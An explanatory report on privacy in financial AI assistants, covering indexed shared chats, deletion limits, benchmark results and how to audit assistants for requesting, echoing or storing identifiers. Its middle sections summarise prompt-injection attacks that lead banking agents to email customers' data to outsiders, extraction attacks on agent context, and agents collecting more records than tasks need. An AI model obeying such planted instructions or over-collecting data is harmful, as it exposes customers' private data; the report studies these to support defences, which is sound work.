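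Sharing features have exposed chats too. ChatGPT users could create a public link to a conversation and tick a box that let search engines find it. In July 2025, Fast Company reported that Google had indexed nearly 4,500 such conversations, some of them very personal. OpenAI removed the option within days, saying it gave people too many chances to share things by accident. In August, Forbes found that Google had indexed more than 370,000 conversations with Grok, xAI's chatbot. Grok's share button published the chat on a web page without warning users that search engines could list it. At least one conversation contained a password.

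A shared page is another stored copy of the conversation, so it needs its own deletion deadline. An assistant that handles money should scan a conversation for identifiers before creating a link, tell search engines not to index the page, and let the link expire after perhaps 30 days. Deleting the original chat should also disable the link, but the operator can't remove copies that other people or search engines have already saved.

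### Why deletion doesn't reach a trained model

Training on a chat makes tiny changes to a huge number of a model's weights, and other training text changes the same weights, so an operator can't look up a single conversation in the model and erase it. Deleting the chat from a database afterwards doesn't reverse those changes. Anthropic tells users that a deleted chat stays in training runs already in progress and in models already trained.

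The only sure way to remove a conversation from a trained model is to retrain the model without it, which is too expensive to do for each deletion request. Unlearning methods are cheaper, but it's hard to prove that they have removed something completely. Evidence on memorisation suggests that the remaining risk is probably very low for a number typed once into a general assistant.

Operators can reduce this problem by waiting until chats are, for example, 60 days old before adding them to a training set, so that users have time to notice a mistake and delete the chat. They should also record which conversations were used to train each model, so that they can leave deleted ones out of the next version and retire the old model on a set date.

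## Testing whether an assistant asks for or repeats identifiers

An operator that limits what its assistant asks for, filters what users type and deletes old conversations may still not know how the finished product behaves. Most published tests check whether a model reveals personal data it already has. The operator also needs to know how often its assistant asks for data it should never have.

No published study appears to count how often assistants in public use ask for identifiers unprompted. The closest is *Privacy and Security Threat for OpenAI GPTs* (2025), which used a language model to examine the data that 1,293 custom versions of ChatGPT were set up to collect through their connections to other software. The model flagged 18 of them (1.4%) for possibly collecting data unrelated to their function. This method would miss a chatbot that asked for a Social Security number in conversation.

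### Answering a stranger's questions about a client

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *FINTRUST*, tested eleven models on financial work, including how they handle private data. For the privacy test, they put made-up clients' details, such as random Social Security, bank account and card numbers, in the context window and asked the model for one of them. One of the three system prompts didn't mention privacy, another hinted at it by saying that a stranger was asking for clients' information, and the third mentioned it explicitly. A second model judged whether each reply answered the question or refused.

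The table shows the percentage of questions each model answered, so lower is better.

| Model | Privacy not mentioned | "A stranger is asking" | Privacy mentioned explicitly |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1 | 94 | 12 | 59 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 100 | 53 | 74 |
| o4-mini | 71 | 36 | 67 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100 | 55 | 83 |
| Qwen3 | 100 | 77 | 86 |
| Llama 4 | 97 | 18 | 81 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 94 | 35 | 71 |
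| DeepSeek-V3 | 100 | 33 | 84 |
| Fin-R1 (finance model) | 100 | 100 | 99 |
| XuanYuan-FinX1 (finance model) | 100 | 93 | 99 |
| DianJin-R1 (finance model) | 100 | 100 | 100 |

GPT-4.1 answered less often than o4-mini under two of the three prompts, although Hu and colleagues call o4-mini the most cautious model. The hint worked better than the explicit mention for nearly every model, probably because it indicated who was asking. An operator's system prompt should therefore state whether the user has signed in and whose records the model can access, as well as instructing the model to protect privacy.

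The first column is less alarming than it looks. With no sign that the person asking is a stranger, a model could reasonably assume that a bank employee wants a client's details. The questions also covered less sensitive facts, such as investment preferences, and the published rates don't separate those from Social Security numbers.

The three finance models did worst, and Hu and colleagues suspect that specialised training made them less cautious. That is plausible, but they didn't test the general models the finance models were built on. A bank that fine-tunes a model should run the same test before and after.

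All eleven models date from 2025 or earlier, and today's leading models are much stronger. The results are a poor guide to what a current assistant would do, but the test is easy to rerun.

### Leaks caused by prompt injection

A stranger can also obtain a customer's data by planting instructions in something the customer's agent reads. *Simple Prompt Injection Attacks Can Leak Personal Data Observed by LLM Agents* (Alizadeh, Samei and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a fictitious banking agent from AgentDojo, a benchmark for attacks on AI agents. The agent had 16 tasks, such as paying a bill or updating an address. The planted instructions were to email the customer's personal data to an outsider before doing the task.

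Across six models, the attack succeeded about 20% of the time on average, and 40% of the time against Llama 4. For most models, the share of tasks completed correctly also fell by 15 to 50 percentage points under attack.

The models protected passwords much better than other data. When the planted text asked only for a password, every model except Llama 4 refused every time. When it asked for other data and no password, Claude 3.5 Sonnet leaked something in 93% of cases. Adding other details to a password request made it more dangerous, and with two added, four of the six models gave up the password at least once. A test that asks only for passwords would therefore make an agent look safer than it is.

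Alizadeh and colleagues then added 32 tasks and tried four defenses on GPT-4o:

- A tool filter let the model use only the tools its task required.
- A detector scanned the text the agent retrieved and stopped the task if it found an attack.
- Repetition restated the user's request after every tool call.
- Delimiters marked retrieved text as data and told the model to ignore instructions inside it.

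| Defense | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed, under attack | Leaks, all 48 tasks | Leaks, original 16 tasks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 81% | 69% | 11.4% | 7.8% |
| Tool filter | 83% | 72% | 1.0% | 3.1% |
| Detector | 48% | 39% | 1.5% | 0% |
| Repetition | 79% | 69% | 7.3% | 0% |
| Delimiters | 73% | 62% | 10.3% | 7.0% |

The tool filter did best on the full set, cutting leaks by about 90% without reducing the number of tasks completed. On the original 16 tasks, however, it cut completion from 88% to 50%, so its effect on completion seems to depend heavily on the task. The detector stopped nearly as many leaks but also blocked much legitimate work.

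The repetition defense blocked every attack on 16 tasks but let through 7.3% of attacks on 48. With four versions of the attack, 16 tasks give only 64 trials, and a defense that leaks more than 4% of the time could still show no leaks in that many. The added tasks also differed from the original 16, and retrieving account information proved riskier than making payments. A bank should therefore test every kind of task its agent performs.

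These six models are also out of date, so their leak rates are weak evidence about current agents. The study's design is more useful because it measures leaks and completed work together.

### Extracting data from an agent's context

Newer models can still leak under a more determined attack. *SPORE* (Cui, Yue and colleagues, 2026) studied an attacker who can message an agent that holds someone else's personal data in its context rather than its weights. The study used 560 items, including Social Security numbers, bank account numbers, phone passwords and addresses.

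In the main setting, the attacker could only send prompts and read the replies. An attack succeeded if it narrowed the secret to at most 20 candidates that included the right one. The last column gives the better of two older attacks.

| Model | Success after one attack | Success within five attacks | Best older attack, within five |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 70% | 80% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 69% | 94% | 54% |
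| GPT-5.4 mini | 61% | 90% | 89% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 35% | 63% | 16% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 22% | 49% | 9% |

The attacker needed about five guesses on average. A sign-in page that locks after three wrong passwords would stop some of these attacks, but a list of 20 possible Social Security numbers is still a serious leak.

In a second setting, the attacker could also see the probabilities the model assigned to alternative words, which some developer services provide. The success rate against GPT-5.4 after one attack rose only slightly, to 73%, so hiding those probabilities would not help much.

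Opus 4.6 resisted both older attacks completely but failed against the new one most of the time. Resisting known attacks is therefore weak evidence that a model will resist future ones. Adding a defensive instruction reduced the attack success rate from 35% to 3% for Qwen3.6-Plus, but only from 69% to 66% for GPT-5.4. Cui and colleagues consider filtering the model's output a workable defense, but removing identifiers before the model reads them is safer.

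The attacker needs a way to reach the agent, such as an unlocked phone. The researchers also say someone could adapt the attack to prompt injection. An assistant is much less exposed if only its owner can address it and it reads no outside text.

### Collecting more than the task needs

An agent with access to records can collect unnecessary data without asking the user anything. *PrivacyPeek* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026) gave ten agents 1,182 harmless tasks in finance, healthcare and other fields. The agents could finish every task with a narrow selection of data, but they could also retrieve more.

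Every agent sometimes took more data than it needed. The rate ranged from 7% for a small Llama model to 52% for Claude Sonnet 4. More capable agents generally took too much more often, but GPT-5.1 completed almost as many tasks as Sonnet 4 with a rate of only 21%. Instructions in the prompt prevented only a small fraction of the excess data collection. Narrower tools, such as one that returns a single balance, should work better.

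Agents can also share more personal data than a task requires. *ToolMinimize* (2026) reports that agents included health details even in requests to financial tools. Task completion stayed at 100% when the unneeded details were removed from each request, but was only 3% with a rival privacy checker. A privacy score is therefore hard to interpret without the task completion rate.

### FinSec and the detection of risky conversations

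Some systems look for danger in the conversation as a whole. Jiang and Wu (2026), in *Conversations Risk Detection LLMs in Financial Agents via Multi-Stage Generative Rollout*, built one called FinSec, which has four layers:

1. Pattern matching looks for signs of money laundering and fraud, such as splitting one large transfer into several small ones.
2. A simulation generates ways the conversation might continue and scores the worst outcome in each.
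3. A language model reads the conversation and labels it safe or unsafe.
4. A weighted sum combines the three results, with the language model's verdict counting for about three quarters.

FinSec reached an F1 score of 0.90 on financial conversations from an existing benchmark, compared with 0.76 for OpenAI's o3 with the benchmark's own prompt. Better prompting alone raised o3 to about 0.83, so FinSec's extra layers account for roughly half of the gain. o3's scores for prompt injection and accidental risks are swapped between the paper's two results tables, so the improvement on each type is uncertain. o3 is also an old model now.

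FinSec is of limited use here because it doesn't check for requests for identifiers as such. When an assistant asks for a Social Security number before comparing two mortgage rates, the exchange doesn't resemble money laundering or an attack.

Jiang and Wu found that o3 became too suspicious in some tests when they told it to think like an attacker as well as classify the conversation. Financial conversations are full of accounts and amounts, so an overly defensive language model checking them can mistake ordinary business for an attack. Asking the model a narrow question, such as "Did the assistant ask the user for any item on this list?", should work better.

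### When an echo does harm

FinTrust counts any answer containing a client's data as a failure. This rule would be too strict for an assistant talking to the person the data belongs to. If a homeowner types an account number, repeating it to them reveals nothing new, but revealing it to someone else is a breach.

| Where the identifier appears | What changes |
| --- | --- |
| In a reply to the user who just typed it | The transcript and log contain another copy, and anyone looking at the screen can read it |
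| In a reply based on an uploaded document or bank record | Someone using the customer's unlocked phone can learn a number they didn't have |
| In a draft email, web form or request to another service | Another person or company may receive it |
| In a conversation title, summary or saved memory | The copy may outlast the conversation |
| In a reply to another customer | A stranger has the number |

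Even repeating an identifier the user already gave makes the log harder to clean. Suppose a filter catches 95% of identifiers before storage. A number that appears once has a 5% chance of being stored. If the assistant repeats it and the filter's errors on the two copies are independent, the chance that at least one copy is stored is 1 − 0.95², or nearly 10%.

Some echoes are useful, such as "the account ending 6789" when a user has two accounts. The assistant rarely needs to repeat a full number, since a user who wants to check for a typing mistake can look at their own message. The last four digits of a Social Security number are more sensitive than those of an account number, and repeating them should count as a harmful echo.

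An assistant can repeat an identifier while refusing to store it, as in "I can't store your Social Security number, 666-12-3456." A judge that only sorts replies into answers and refusals would pass this reply, so the test also needs to search each reply for the exact number.

### Designing an audit

An operator needs an audit that runs its complete assistant through many realistic conversations, because published tests can't measure how its own combination of model, instructions, tools and filters behaves.

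#### Scripted users

The audit should concentrate on situations in which an assistant is most likely to ask for too much personal data. Many of these involve one of three kinds of user.

| User | What the user does | Failure to look for |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hesitates | Gives few facts and asks, "What do you need from me?" | The assistant includes an identifier or credential in its list |
| Volunteers data | Types a made-up Social Security number in the first message | The assistant repeats it, saves it or asks for a birth date to go with it |
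| Gets stuck | Can't sign in, or keeps hearing that no account matches | The assistant asks for a password, code or full account number to "look it up" |

Each type of user should attempt every task on the operator's list of permitted questions. A second language model can play the user, working from a sheet of fixed facts so that it doesn't invent new ones. Simulated users are probably more patient and articulate than real ones, so some opening messages should come from real conversations with the personal data removed.

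The scripts should also include cases where mentioning an identifier is correct. If the homeowner asks how to apply for a loan, the assistant should pass if it says "You'll need to enter your Social Security number on the lender's form" and fail if it says "Type your Social Security number here."

If the agent uses a browser, the audit should also include fake sign-in pages. *CredLeakBench* (2026) tests whether agents give credentials to deceptive sites and whether protecting credentials interferes with authorised work. An operator can test both with a test account by sending the agent to the real sign-in page in some runs and to an imitation in others.

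#### Separate counts for asking, echoing and storing

Each fault needs its own count and its own denominator:

- **Asking:** conversations with at least one forbidden request, divided by all conversations.
- **Echoing:** conversations in which the assistant repeated an identifier, divided by those in which it had one to repeat.
- **Storing:** made-up identifiers found where they shouldn't be, divided by all those entered.

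Suppose an audit has 100 users of each type. The assistant asks for a password in four conversations, all with users who are stuck. It repeats the Social Security number to 12 of the 100 users who volunteer one, and all 100 numbers turn up in an error log. A single privacy score would hide that these are three separate problems. The first probably needs a better procedure for locked-out customers, the second a check on replies, and the third a change to the logging software.

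The audit should also record whether the assistant completed the task, because an assistant that refuses to discuss money would score perfectly on all three counts. In the *PrivacyPeek* tests, the rate of excessive collection rose for all ten agents when Zhang, Han and colleagues included only completed tasks.

#### Canaries in logs and memory

A test of storage should have each scripted user type a different canary, so that a number found in a log can be traced to one conversation. A random valid Social Security number may belong to a real person, but a filter may ignore a number that the government never issues. One solution is to use the nearly one million numbers beginning with 666, which belong to nobody, and set the filter to treat them as valid during the test.

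The next day, the operator searches every store on its retention schedule for each canary, with and without hyphens. It should also:

- open a new chat from the same test account and ask what the assistant remembers
- ask the same question from a different test account, where any canary would be a serious failure
- record what the web page sends to other companies while the test user types
- search again after the deletion deadline.

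Debugging logs deserve particular attention because agent software often feeds printed debugging messages back into the context window, so a password printed for a programmer can also reach the model. *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (Chen, 2026) examined 17,022 add-ons for AI agents and found credential leaks in 520 of them. Debug logging accounted for 73.5% of the flaws.

#### Scoring the conversations

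Ordinary software can detect when an assistant repeats an identifier by searching its replies for the canary, a fake identifier planted in the test conversation. Requests for identifiers are harder to detect because the assistant can word them in many ways, so a language model should check for them and a person should read every reply it flags. The person should also read a random sample of the replies it didn't flag to estimate how many requests the model misses.

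Testers should run each script several times, because a model may refuse once and comply the next time. Hu and colleagues describe GPT-4.1's refusals as random and unstable, even though the model did best under the prompt that mentioned a stranger.

### How many conversations to run

A small audit can find no failures even when an assistant sometimes asks for identifiers. If an assistant asks for an identifier in a share *p* of conversations, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent conversations is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. An assistant that fails 1% of the time would therefore pass a 300-conversation audit with probability 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%.

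When a test finds no failures, the usual 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the rate at which that result would have a 5% chance of occurring. It is approximately 3 divided by the number of conversations tested.

| Conversations with no failures | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures per million at that rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 3.0% | 30,000 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3,000 |
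| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |

If an assistant has no failures in 300 test conversations, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is about 1%. The true rate may be far lower, but this test can't rule out 10,000 failures a month for an operator with a million monthly conversations. One failure in 300 raises the bound to about 1.6%, and two raise it to about 2.1%.

The bound applies separately to each group. To show that the rate is below about 1% for each of the three types of user, the operator needs 300 clean conversations with each type, or 900 in total. To show the same for each of the 24 combinations of user type and task, it needs 7,200. A language model can play the user in that many conversations overnight, so the main expense is probably the staff time to check the results.

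#### Repeated scripts

Running ten scripts 30 times each doesn't produce 300 independent conversations, because runs of the same script tend to succeed or fail together. Statisticians estimate the equivalent number of independent conversations like this:

effective number = *n* ÷ (1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*)

Here *m* is the number of runs per script and *ρ* measures how similar those runs are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). With 30 runs per script and a *ρ* of 0.2, 300 conversations give about as much information as 44 independent ones, and the upper bound rises from 1% to nearly 7%. Writing more scripts therefore helps more than rerunning the same ones.

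#### Rare situations

An audit of randomly chosen conversations can miss a fault that affects few users. Suppose 2% of conversations are with users who are locked out of their accounts, and the assistant asks for a password in 10% of those. It would then ask for a password in 2,000 of every million conversations. A random sample of 300 would include about six locked-out users and have a 55% chance of showing no password requests. A sample of 300 conversations with locked-out users would show about 30.

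The failure rate in scripted tests is therefore higher than in daily use. To estimate the rate in daily use, the operator multiplies each group's failure rate by that group's share of real conversations and adds the results.

#### Errors by the judge

If the judge catches only 80% of forbidden requests, the operator has to divide the original 1% upper bound by 0.8, so 300 conversations without a flag give a bound of about 1.25%. This correction assumes the operator knows the judge's accuracy, which is another reason for people to read some of the conversations the judge passes.

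### Repeating the audit after changes

An audit describes one version of the assistant, so the operator should repeat it after every change of model and after significant changes to the system prompt, tools or filters. In the trial of chatbots built to collect data, one small model asked for personal details much less often than the others given the same sets of instructions. In FinTrust, changing the system prompt lowered GPT-4.1's answer rate from 94% to 12%.

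A model provider may update a model without changing its name. If the provider offers fixed, dated versions, the operator should use one and audit each new version before switching to it. If it doesn't, a short weekly test can catch large changes.

Small increases in the failure rate are hard to detect. For an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 1% to 2%, the operator needs about 2,300 independent conversations with each version. With 300 each, it would expect about three failures from the old version and six from the new one, a difference that could easily be chance. Using the same scripts for both versions makes the comparison more sensitive. The operator should also keep some scripts from the people who adjust the assistant, because they may otherwise fix the tested wording without fixing the underlying fault.

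The operator should run the audit with and without its check on outgoing replies. If the model asks for a password in 1% of conversations and the check blocks 90% of those requests, users see a request in 0.1% of conversations. An operator that looks only at the final figure could fail to notice that a new model asks five times as often until someone changes or disables the check.

A journalist, regulator or consumer group can run part of the audit without the company's help. They can count how often the assistant asks for or repeats identifiers, check whether fake identifiers they planted earlier appear in later chats, and watch what the page sends to trackers. They can't search the company's logs or backups, so they have to rely on the company's records or an inspection to find out what is stored.
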